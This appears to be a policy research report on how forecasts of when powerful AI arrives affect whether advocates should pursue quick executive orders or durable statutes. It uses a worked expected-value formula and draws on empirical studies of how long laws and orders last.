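# How AI timelines change the value of durable and quick policy wins

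## AI timelines, the critical period and the tools governments use

Policies on artificial intelligence (AI) differ in how soon they take effect and how long they last. A US president can sign an executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies, in a day, and a later president can revoke it just as quickly. A statute, a law made by a legislature, often takes years to pass and more years to take full effect, but after that only another law or a court can remove it. People who work on AI policy have limited time and political capital, so they often have to choose between a quick win, which can take effect within months but can often disappear as fast, and a durable win, which is hard to repeal but usually slow to arrive.

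Whether a quick or a durable policy win is the better choice depends on when AI becomes powerful enough to do its greatest harm. Suppose a rule requiring safety tests of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) starts to apply in 2026, and a new president repeals it in 2029. If the most dangerous AI arrives in 2028, the rule is in force when it matters most, while developers build and test that AI. If that AI arrives in 2035, the rule has been gone for six years, and its only remaining value is in what it left behind, such as testing methods that companies kept using. A statute whose duties start in 2031 would come too late for the 2028 system but could still govern the 2035 one.

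An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. A useful timeline gives probabilities for a range of years, because two forecasters with the same median estimate of 2030 may disagree widely about how likely AI is to reach that level by 2028 or by 2040. The critical period is the time when decisions about very powerful AI most affect whether the outcome is good or catastrophic. Forecasters predict when particular systems will arrive but rarely when the critical period will occur, so policy planners have to estimate from those dates when it might begin and end.

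### What forecasters are timing

Forecasts that look contradictory are often about different events. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several that people confuse: the first system with some given capability, the first large effect on the physical world, the moment when AI has taken over AI research and humans are no longer involved, a visible takeover by AI, and human extinction. The list also includes a "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. This is the closest concept in the forecasting literature to the end of the critical period. A government could pass it without noticing, because AI might still appear to be under control.

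Many forecasters focus on AI that automates AI research because such a system could help build a better one, which could then do the same. With this feedback loop, going from automated research to far stronger AI might take only months. People who expect the loop to run fast place the critical period close to the automation of research. People who expect physical bottlenecks and slow adoption to hold AI back place it later and expect it to last longer.

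Small changes in a question's wording also shift forecast dates a lot. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, describes a 2023 survey in which thousands of AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better or more cheaply than humans by 2047. They gave only a 20% chance that AI would be able to automate every occupation by 2079. Occupations are bundles of tasks, so the two answers should be close. The review suggests that respondents may have imagined people still preferring humans for a few jobs, or may not have thought hard about the question.

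The most common label, artificial general intelligence (AGI), has no settled meaning either. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) use it for systems at least as good as humans at most economically valuable cognitive work. They think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, and possibly earlier. They also note that some researchers avoid the term.

### Current forecasts

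Some of the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all say they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only its automated researchers than only the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

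Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that the developer Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model forecasts had put the probability of such a speed-up by November at under 4%.

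The group's methods give arrival dates that span more than a year. Among runs of the forecasters' main model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, the median arrival is February 2027. It is later if the runs must also match a slower pace in May. A straight-line projection of AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, and a projection of developers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. An individual forecaster's uncertainty can be much wider. In the AI Futures Project update of August 2026, one of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, put the chance of an "automated coder" at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, leaving a 20% chance that it would come later or never. The automated coder is a less demanding milestone, defined as AI that a company would give up its human software engineers to keep. The group has since moved its estimates earlier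 because of the METR report.

All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development. This seriously limits their use for judging policy, because a rule that worked might slow it. The forecasts estimate how much time governments have if they do nothing, and some policies would be worth having mainly because they give governments more time.

Mowshowitz is somewhat less certain about 2027. He puts the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving that year at a little under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it had appeared by the end of 2028. In the same post, he reports the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that AI could take over within six to twelve months, which would mean that the critical period has already begun.

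Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' probability forecasts, give a later date for a different event. About 1,900 people have answered its question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, and their median answer in late 2026 was 15 April 2030. In February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, the forecasters averaged a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. One of the definition's four parts requires general robotic abilities. Robotics lags behind, so AI could transform office work and research before it met the test. The definition is too easy in another respect, because it does not require long independent projects or new scientific insight.

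The expert survey's forecast for AGI is decades later. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers collected in April and May 2026 from a standing panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Respondents forecast the year in which most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it happens, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events, gave a median year of 2047.

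Those years exclude the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including it lowers the chance by 2039 from 25% to roughly 20% (0.8 × 0.25) and moves the date at which the chance reaches 50% to some years after 2050. Yet the same experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did. Many of them evidently think AI could remake society before it meets the survey's definition of AGI, so a median of 2050 for AGI does not mean the critical period will be in 2050.

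Since 2025 the forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In early 2025 the median on a Metaculus question written by Matthew Barnett (2020) was April 2030, and the middle half of the distribution ran from October 2026 to April 2038. By October 2025 the median had moved to October 2033, and a year later it was back at April 2030.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts also moved later and then earlier again. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario of runaway progress, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and their medians were somewhat later. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In April 2026, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the November update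 followed. The expert panel's views changed less, with its average rating of AI's importance by 2040 rising from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale between summer 2025 and spring 2026. Forecasts that shift by three years within eighteen months are awkward for legislators, because a major law can take that long to pass.

Forecasters who expected faster AI progress have been more accurate so far. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The expert panel's short-term forecasts also seem too slow. The experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would manage, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the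 survey closed, METR credited a model with 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel also answered before METR's report on Anthropic. These results are a reason to lean earlier than 2050, but a good record on software tasks over eighteen months is only weak evidence of how soon AI will match professionals in every occupation. The critical period could still open in 2027 or in the late 2030s, and which to plan for is disputed.

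### The tools, from fastest to slowest

Governments and companies have seven main tools for shaping what AI developers do. The times below are rough estimates of how long each tool takes to adopt. They don't include the further months or years that many laws allow before their requirements apply.

| Tool | Who adopts it | Usual time to adopt | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitment | The company's leadership | Days to months | The company |
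| Executive order | The US president | Days to months | Any later president, by signature; Congress; the courts |
| Agency rule | A federal agency acting under a statute | One to several years; weeks under an exemption | The agency, through a new rule; Congress; the courts |
| State statute | A state legislature and governor | Months to two years | The legislature; the courts; Congress, by preemption |
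| Federal statute | Both houses of Congress and the president | Often several years; weeks in an emergency | Congress, through a new statute; the courts |
| EU regulation | The European Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Two to four years for a major law | The same institutions, by the same procedure; the EU's Court of Justice |
| Treaty | National governments, usually with their parliaments' approval | Several years, sometimes decades | Any member for itself, usually by giving notice |

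The fast tools have weaknesses besides being easy to repeal. A company that promises to test its models can drop the promise when a competitor pulls ahead. An executive order directs federal agencies, but it can place duties on private companies only where the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president that power. Much of an order's effect therefore comes through what the government buys, funds or tests.

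Agency rules fall between executive orders and statutes in durability. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally has to publish a draft, take public comments and respond to the important ones before it issues a final rule. Repealing the rule means going through the same steps again, so a hostile successor needs a year or more, while revoking an executive order could take an afternoon. But agencies can skip the comment stage for military and foreign affairs matters, and Congress can strike down a recent rule by simple majorities if the president agrees.

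Statutes last because the obstacles that slow their passage also slow their repeal. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate to get past a filibuster, and a bill that has not passed when a two-year Congress ends has to start again. State legislatures usually move faster, but their laws can also be preempted, or displaced by federal law. A clause in a federal bill could override a statute that California spent a year negotiating. An EU regulation applies directly in all 27 member states, and its opponents cannot begin a formal repeal without a proposal from the Commission.

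Treaties are an exception to the pattern that slower policy tools are harder to undo. US ratification requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate, yet in 2019 the Trump administration left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in force since 1988, on six months' notice and without a vote in Congress. Treaties can also be agreed quickly when political conditions are right. In 1963, after years of failed talks, American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks, and it was in force by October.

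The speed of treaties matters a good deal to people with short timelines. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the danger from AI very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Treaties are the slowest tool governments have, and on this view the world may need one by 2027. Lifland proposes starting with a faster measure, a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, and negotiating the agreement in the time gained.

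Most disagreements over which policy tool to use stem from two intuitions. One is that only policies in force during the critical period matter, so a law that takes effect afterwards has no value. The other is that only entrenched law is reliable, because a policy that a government can revoke in a day may be gone before the critical period begins.

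## Calculating what a policy is worth when AI arrives early or late

Each of these intuitions is right only on some timelines, and a short calculation can show where the answer changes. The formula below is an illustration made for this report. Its inputs are guesses, so it can't estimate the value of a real policy, but it does show which guesses determine whether a quick win or a durable one is worth more.

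### The formula, one term at a time

A planner first lists the possible dates of the critical period and gives each a probability, *p*, with the probabilities adding up to 1.

The next term, *a*, is the chance that a government has adopted the policy and its duties are binding by a given date. It depends on both politics and the lag before the duties take effect. A bill that is sure to pass but will bind only in 2030 has an *a* of 0 for 2028 and 1 for 2031. Many bills never pass. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025, two and a half years after the government introduced it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI governance, includes the act among its cases.

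Survival, *s*, is the chance that the policy, once adopted, is still in force at the date in question. The effect, *e*, is how much good the policy does if it is in force during the critical period. The unit can be anything, such as a cut of one percentage point in the chance of catastrophe, as long as it is the same for every policy being compared.

For each date, the planner multiplies these four numbers together. The policy's value, *V*, is the total over all the dates plus a last term, *L*, for its expected lasting effect, meaning whatever it changes in the world that remains after repeal:

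*V* = Σ *p*(*t*) × *a*(*t*) × *s*(*t*) × *e*(*t*) + *L*

Here *t* stands for a possible date, and Σ means "add up over all dates".

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on when to spend resources on making AI go well, similarly considers the probability of each timeline alongside the impact a strategy would have in that timeline. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, also says that people should in theory weight the impact of their actions in each timeline by its likelihood. The formula splits impact into adoption, survival and effect because quick and durable policies differ in those respects.

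The terms can depend on one another, so each needs its own value for every date. If very powerful AI is close, a frightening incident may be close too, which could make a legislature much more willing to act. But Delaney argues that if the Trump administration is unusually unwilling to regulate AI for safety, advocates have better prospects on timelines that extend beyond its term.

### A worked example

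Suppose that in December 2026 an advocate can work on either an executive order or a federal statute, each of which would require safety tests of frontier AI. The following numbers are invented.

The order has a 50% chance of adoption and would start working within months. It would then stay in force until the presidency changes hands in January 2029, and it has a 30% chance of surviving the change. The statute has a 20% chance of adoption and would bind only from mid-2029. If the critical period comes after that, an adopted statute has a 95% chance of still being in force. The order's effect is 1 and the statute's is 2, because a statute can impose duties and penalties that an order cannot.

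Let *q* be the probability that the critical period comes before January 2029, and 1 − *q* the probability that it comes after mid-2029. The example ignores the months between those dates, as well as the few months before the order starts working. It also assumes no lasting effects.

If the critical period comes early, the order is worth 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5. If it comes late, the order is worth 0.5 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.15. Weighting these by their probabilities gives 0.5*q* + 0.15(1 − *q*), or 0.15 + 0.35*q*.

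The statute is worth nothing in the early case, because its duties won't have taken effect. In the late case it is worth 0.2 × 0.95 × 2 = 0.38. Its value is therefore 0.38(1 − *q*).

| Chance of an early critical period (*q*) | Order | Statute | Statute that binds in time for half the early cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.150 | 0.380 | 0.380 |
| 20% | 0.220 | 0.304 | 0.342 |
| 32% | 0.262 | 0.258 | 0.319 |
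| 50% | 0.325 | 0.190 | 0.285 |
| 70% | 0.395 | 0.114 | 0.247 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.190 |

The order is worth more than three times as much as the statute if *q* is 70%, but less than the statute if *q* is 20%. The two are equal when 0.15 + 0.35*q* = 0.38 − 0.38*q*, or when *q* is about 32%. An advocate who thinks the chance of an early critical period is higher than that should work on the order.

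The last column shows the gain from a faster statute. If the duties take effect soon enough to cover half of the early cases, the statute is worth 0.19 when AI arrives early, half of its full 0.38, and the break-even point rises to about 43%. Bringing forward the start date can therefore matter as much as winning votes, although a faster start may be harder to get through a legislature.

The break-even point also depends on the other inputs. It rises to 55% if the statute's chance of adoption doubles to 40%, and falls to 14% if the order's chance of surviving the change of president doubles to 60%. The example's 30% chance of survival is pessimistic, since presidents leave most of their predecessors' orders in place, but a politically contested order on AI may be less likely to survive than most.

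### Repeal risk and lag

The worked example takes the strict view that a policy counts only if it is in force during the critical period. Lasting longer adds no value, so a statute that stands for fifty years scores no higher than one that Congress repeals the day after the critical period ends. If the period ends in 2028, an order signed in early 2027 needs to last less than two years.

It might well last that long, because the risk of reversal is concentrated around changes of government. For example, in February 1993 Bill Clinton revoked the first President Bush's order on what federal contractors must tell workers about union dues. George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009. Each reversal came within weeks of an inauguration, and the policy stood for eight years between reversals.

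A planner who spreads the risk of losing such an order evenly over time will undervalue it on a short timeline. The order in the example has a 70% chance of being gone soon after January 2029. If that risk built up at a steady rate from December 2026, the order would have only a 55% chance of surviving to the end of 2027. With the risk concentrated at the inauguration, that chance is close to 100%.

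An order can still be overturned while the president who signed it is in office. Lowande and Poznansky (2024) studied nearly 6,500 US executive orders in *Executive action that lasts* and found that about 29% of revocations were made by the president who had signed the order. Courts can also block an order at any time. But a modest risk changes the example little. A 10% chance that the order is revoked or blocked before January 2029 raises the break-even point only from 32% to 35%.

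Lag can reduce a statute's value more than repeal risk reduces an order's. At a *q* of 70%, the order would be worth 0.5 if no successor could revoke it, and repeal risk lowers that by 0.105. The statute would be worth 0.38 if it bound immediately, and lag lowers that by 0.266. Lag causes the larger loss whenever *q* is above about 48%.

The statute's lag of two and a half years may also be optimistic. *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's set of proposals for slowing AI development by regulation, says the US government could already require companies to slow down, with little setup time. A reader commenting on the project's blog objected that no existing statute mentions limits on training or computing power, and that the Supreme Court had recently refused to read a broad power over tariffs into an emergency-powers law. The reader estimated that a new statute would take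 four to six years to become an enforceable rule, because Congress would have to pass it and fund an agency, which would then typically need another 12 to 24 months to write the rule.

Another reader pointed out in reply that Congress can draft and pass a bill within days in an acute emergency, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But a statute passed that quickly may still need an agency to fill in the details, and the estimate of four to six years fits that kind of statute best. A law that itself spells out companies' duties and sets a start date can bind them much sooner.

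### How likely is an early critical period?

The break-even points of 32% and 43% fall between the values of *q* that current timeline forecasts suggest. Lifland and colleagues, who expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, would presumably put *q* well above both points, while the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, taken at face value, would put it well below them.

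Forecasts that share most of a model can still fall on opposite sides of the next inauguration, in January 2029. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adapts the AI Futures Project's model and predicts that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in February 2029. The date depends heavily on how fast AI gets better at judging whether a promising research result has real value outside the tests. ronbodkin assumes that this skill improves slowly because it is hard to measure. If it improves as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, the predicted date becomes June 2027.

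*Timelines to what?*, a career-planning essay for people who work on AI, estimates when people will make the most important decisions about AI, rather than when AI will reach some level of capability. It gives rough figures, which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt endorsed in conversation, for how this "decision importance" is spread over time: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. This distribution is noticeably later than the essay's reading of Greenblatt's capability forecasts, which is a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. Some of the most important decisions will come after AI research is fully automated.

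With a *q* of 15%, the statute in the worked example is worth 0.323 and the order is worth 0.203. The gap narrows if the pessimistic reader is right about lag, because a statute that did not bind until 2033 would also miss the 25% of importance in 2029–2032 and be worth only 0.228.

*Timelines to what?* then triples the weight of the years before 2029 and cuts the weight of the years after 2036 to a third. It argues that a person's work achieves more if the critical period comes soon, because fewer people will have started working on the problem and it is easier to predict which companies, techniques and political leaders will matter. The adjustment raises the share before 2029 from 15% to about 44%. At that *q* the result reverses, and the order comes out ahead by 0.304 to 0.213.

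The adjustment fits the formula, since a rule could have a larger effect in a world with few other safeguards. The size of the multipliers is much less certain. The essay takes them from answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey and says they may be "totally wrong". With them, a year before 2029 counts about 4.4 times as much as the average later year of equal importance. The order needs a factor of only 2.6 to match the alternative, so the result would hold even if the multipliers were fairly far off.

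Forethought is more sceptical of giving short timelines extra weight. Longer timelines give people working on AI risk more time to build up money, staff and understanding before the critical period. They may also lead to a better future if humanity avoids an AI takeover, because institutions will have had longer to prepare. Forethought estimates that such a future is worth 30–50% more if fully automated AI research arrives by 2035 than if it arrives by 2027. A policy aimed at the earlier date would therefore have to reduce the risk of takeover by 30–50% more than one aimed at the later date to do as much good. Forethought still thinks it plausible that researchers and policymakers who can act immediately should focus on short timelines, but its reasoning gives little support to a factor as high as 4.4.

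### When the critical period spans an election

The critical period may last for years, though the worked example treats it as a single moment. For illustration, the AI Futures Project supposes that development at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that can automate all coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. An 18-month period starting in 2028 would run past the inauguration in January 2029.

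Suppose the critical period runs from July 2028 to June 2030 and every month matters equally. The order is safe for about seven of the 24 months and has a 30% chance of covering the other 17, which makes it worth about 0.25. The statute covers only the last 12 months and is worth 0.19. The order is worth more, though by a smaller margin than if the whole period fell before the inauguration.

However, some months may matter more than others. The AI Futures Project notes that the early stages of such a transition may carry less risk than the later ones, when AI systems are more capable. If three quarters of the importance falls in the second year, the order's value drops to 0.20 and the statute's rises to about 0.29. The statute is then worth more, even though it misses the first half of the critical period.

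A long critical period can also make the two policies complements. If the order covers the first months and the statute takes over later, together they protect against dangers that either would miss alone. If a single lapse is enough to cause a catastrophe, covering only part of the period is worth much less than these averages suggest, and a gap between the order's repeal and the statute's start date could undo the benefit of both.

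### What happens after the critical period

On the strict view, it doesn't matter whether a rule lasts beyond the critical period. But if humanity survives that period, people will still have to decide how to use very powerful AI and who controls it. Forethought therefore counts two kinds of impact: reducing the risk of an AI takeover, and improving the future if no takeover happens. A statute that takes effect too late to reduce takeover risk could still improve that future.

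*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on the development of the internet to argue that early policy choices shape long-term outcomes. It adds that the chance to set up effective rules may not last. This history lends some support to both quick and durable policies, because a quick rule can set the pattern for later law and a durable one keeps its influence for longer.

To include the aftermath in the example, suppose that being in force afterwards is worth half as much as being in force during the critical period, and that the order faces no further risk after January 2029. The order then gains 0.075 and the statute 0.19, whatever *q* is. The break-even point rises from 32% to 47%, so an advocate needs to be more confident of short timelines to prefer the order.

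That overstates the statute's gain, because a catastrophe could leave nothing for it to improve. After what Mowshowitz calls the point of no return, a law could still exist but change nothing. Forethought therefore multiplies the value of improving the future by the chance of avoiding a takeover. If that chance is 50%, the two gains are halved and the break-even point falls back to 39%. People who think catastrophe is very likely should therefore stay close to the strict view.

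### Rules that change the timeline

The calculation has so far treated the date of the critical period as fixed, but some policies are meant to postpone it. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. Lifland projects that such a rule, if it applied to every model improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

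Other estimates are similar. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has promised to try delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

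Limits on computing power might delay AI for longer. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose letting each company use at most 15% of its computing power to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", the rapid progress they expect once AI improves AI.

These delays change *q* by different amounts. A four-month delay pushes the start of the critical period past January 2029 only if the period would otherwise have begun in the last four months of 2028. If a long delay shifts 30 percentage points of probability from before January 2029 to after mid-2029, *q* falls from 70% to 40%. The order's value then drops from 0.395 to 0.290, and the statute's doubles from 0.114 to 0.228.

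If the order itself caused the delay, the strict calculation would give it a lower value as a result. The delay would push the critical period into years when a new president might already have revoked the order, and the calculation leaves out the value of the extra time. A planner can correct this by estimating how well things are likely to go with the policy and without it, using a different set of dates for each, and taking the difference.

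Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to set up a more durable regime. A quick rule could help establish one. Under their plan, companies would disclose how they use their computing power, and auditors would check the figures. If the government later made a slowdown compulsory, officials could write the rules faster because the checking system would already exist. In the formula, this raises the later law's chance of adoption and shortens its lag. If adopting the order raised the statute's chance of passing from 20% to 25%, the break-even point would fall from 32% to 27%. The order could also lower the statute's chance of passing, if politicians treated it as a reason not to legislate.

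A policy meant to cause a long delay must also last a long time. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a proposal by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040. There will be three presidential inaugurations before then, in 2029, 2033 and 2037. An executive order with a 30% chance of surviving each one would have less than a 3% chance of lasting until 2040, while a statute with a 95% chance of surviving each one would have an 86% chance. If a government dropped the policy partway through, development could speed up again before the world was ready.

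### Effects that outlast repeal

A new president can revoke a policy but can't always reverse its results. Lowande and Poznansky distinguish between a policy, which states what the government should do, and its outcomes, which are what happens. Joe Biden paused construction of Donald Trump's wall on the Mexican border in 2021, but miles of barrier were already standing. A later government can't make declassified information secret again, and can't easily reclaim land that an earlier one sold.

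Lasting effects can offset much of an order's repeal risk. Suppose half of the order's benefit remains after a new president revokes it. In the late case, multiplying the chance of adoption, the chance of revocation and the share that remains adds 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.175. This brings the order's value to 0.325, close to the statute's 0.38, and lowers the break-even point from 32% to 10%. If about two thirds of the benefit remains, the order matches the statute even when an early critical period is impossible.

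How much of a policy's effect remains after repeal depends on what the policy does. The AI Futures Project has suggested requiring developers to spend some of their computing power on safety research and to publish nearly all of that research, and anything published would stay public after repeal. Controls on chip exports may also have lasting effects if they leave a rival with fewer data centres when they end. A duty to test each new model has less lasting effect. Companies may keep the methods and the trained staff, but they can stop testing as soon as the duty ends, and the models that most need testing may not have been built by then.

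Most executive orders now resemble the testing duty more than the border wall. According to Lowande and Poznansky, a majority of orders until the early 1950s had direct and immediate consequences for government property or staff, such as selling land or deploying troops. Since the Reagan administration, only about one in five has had them. The rest mostly change how agencies work or start a process that may lead to a policy later, and their effects depend on officials continuing to carry them out. Assuming that half the original benefit of such an order lasts is probably too generous, and its chance of surviving the next president matters much more.

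## How long laws and executive orders last

The worked example's survival figures, 95% for an adopted statute and 30% for an executive order after a change of president, were guesses. Research on US laws suggests the guess for statutes is reasonable. The guess for orders is harder to check because published revocation rates include thousands of orders that no later president had much reason to revoke.

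### Proposals that barely passed or barely failed

A law that is still in force after fifty years might exist even if the original vote had failed, because a popular idea would probably have become law at some point anyway. Zach Freitas-Groff (2023), in *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?*, gets around this problem by looking at close referendums. He collected more than 800 policies that US states had put to a vote since 1900, all with results within 2.5 percentage points of the passing threshold, and checked whether each one was in place in later years.

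A proposal that wins 50.5% of the vote is probably not meaningfully more popular than one that wins 49.5%. Both face similar opponents, and rain on polling day could have swapped their results. If the narrow winners are in force much more often decades later, the most likely reason is that they passed. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. They estimate how the later outcome varies with vote share on each side of the threshold, then measure the jump at the threshold.

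Freitas-Groff found that passing a referendum made the policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in place 20, 40 or even 100 years later. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Many of those that failed had become law at a later attempt, usually within the first few years or decades.

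The figure of almost 80% is the one to compare with the formula's survival term. Even if all the losses had come at a steady rate in the first ten years, a law would have had about a 91% chance of lasting four years, so a 95% chance of surviving a similar period is plausible.

The 40-point gap measures how much difference the vote made, after allowing for losing proposals that became law later. Just after a vote, the gap is close to 100 points because the winning proposals have become law and the losing ones haven't. It shrinks as supporters of the losing proposals try again and some of them pass. A narrow win therefore makes the most difference in its first few years, the years that matter most on a short timeline.

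Freitas-Groff attributes this persistence to fading attention. Interest in an issue tends to be unusually high around the vote, and once it fades, few people try to repeal a law or revive a failed proposal. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds in response to a policy, or that policies built up their own support. Neither his own ratings of the policies' importance nor official forecasts of their cost predicted how long the effect lasted, which suggests that the persistence isn't limited to trivial policies.

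People who evaluate policy campaigns have often assumed that a win gives a policy about five extra years in force. Freitas-Groff puts the average at 100 years or more. The commenter Vasco Grilo objected that evaluators may choose a short period partly to allow for benefits that shrink over time. Freitas-Groff agreed that assumptions about how long a policy lasts and how its benefits shrink are linked, but still thought five to ten years was too short by a factor of about ten.

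### Congress, other countries and policies open to bargaining

Referendums are an unusual way to make law, so Freitas-Groff also gathered data on bills in Congress and referendums outside the United States, and used existing data on state legislation. The samples for Congress and other countries are much smaller and cover fewer years, but the pattern is similar. Persistence may be somewhat lower for proposals with broad support. In his simulations, the effect of passing a proposal with more than 55% support was about a quarter smaller after 100 years, because such proposals are more likely to pass eventually.

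He also found signs that policies persist less when politicians can bargain over the details. In his case studies of Congress, bills that failed often passed later in a weaker form, and he saw a similar result for taxes. A frontier AI bill is probably more like these than like a yes-or-no referendum, because negotiators can change which models it covers, how large the fines are and when the duties start. If a defeated bill is likely to pass later in a weaker form, the benefit of winning the first time is the difference between the strong version and the weak one, plus the law's effects in the years before the weak one would have passed.

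### Trying again after a defeat

Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, used the same method to study what happens soon after a vote. They examined 1,640 referendums on whether to borrow money or raise taxes to protect open land, held in 1,031 US municipalities between 1988 and 2012. Within five years, places that had narrowly voted no held about 0.5 more of these referendums than places that had narrowly voted yes, and passed about 0.28 more. They conclude that, of the places that vote no, nearly half try again and over a quarter succeed.

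An early defeat is therefore often temporary, but reversing it takes time. The difference in referendums passed was only about 0.1 after one year. On these figures, supporters of a rule that lost narrowly in 2027 would have a poor chance of getting it by 2028 but a fair chance by 2032.

Some of the loss was also permanent. Average funding for land conservation in the places that first voted no never caught up with funding in the places that first voted yes. Most of the places that first voted no had not passed a later measure, and proposed funding tended to fall in later votes. If a developer buys a farm between the first vote and the second, winning the second vote won't bring the farm back. A safety rule that passes after a company has built a dangerous model has a similar problem.

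Land votes differ from AI laws because a town that has approved one purchase can vote again to buy more land. The study therefore compares how often places return to the ballot as well as whether they reverse a defeat. It is better evidence that campaigners persist than of how likely a particular AI bill is to pass on a second attempt.

### How often presidents revoke earlier orders

The best-known study of how long executive orders last, political scientist Sharece Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), analysed revocations between 1937 and 2013 and tested whether an order's lifespan depends on the order itself and on the later political climate. *Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript on the same subject, reports that presidents revoked 31% of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. Excluding ceremonial orders, they revoked 972 of the 2,951 issued between 1955 and 2013, or 33%. An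 order had about a 1.1% chance of being revoked in any given year.

Lowande and Poznansky count roughly 1,600 revocations from 1937 to January 2021, about a quarter of all orders. The counts differ partly because the studies cover different periods and define revocation differently. Presidents also use words such as "revoke", "supersede" and "nullify" loosely, so any count involves some judgement.

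The most reliable predictor of revocation is political distance between the sitting president and the one who issued the order, because presidents gain most from changing the orders of predecessors they disagree with. *Between Two Fires* also finds that presidents are less likely to revoke orders when they face political opposition. The odds of revocation were 86% lower when the other party controlled Congress than when the president's own party did, and 83% lower when 46% of the public disapproved of the president than when 28% did. Orders on foreign policy and orders based on a recent statute were less likely to be revoked, while prominent orders were more likely to be changed.

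Those percentages may be less precise than they look. Lowande and Poznansky reran Thrower's 2017 analysis after correcting errors in the data, including 65 orders attributed to the wrong revoking president. The estimated effects of most political factors grew, shrank or changed direction depending on which other variables were in the model. The effect of disagreement between presidents was the most consistent. *Between Two Fires* uses a different statistical model but relies on the same official records, so its figures for Congress and public opinion may be similarly sensitive to the choice of variables.

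### Why the average is a poor guide to a contested order

Lowande and Poznansky found that only 11% of non-ceremonial orders were revoked in the next presidential term. A successor from the opposing party raised the chance of revocation by about 4.5 percentage points. If an AI order faced only this average risk, it would have roughly an 85% chance of surviving a change of party. In the worked example, the order would then be worth 0.425 even when AI arrives late, compared with 0.38 for the statute, so the order would be the better choice on every timeline.

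But most executive orders are routine. They delegate a task, adjust a pay scale or set up a committee, and the next president has little reason to change them. Suppose one order in ten is politically contested, and the next president revokes 80% of the contested orders and 3% of the rest. The overall rate would then be about 11%, the same as the measured average, even though most of the contested orders would be gone.

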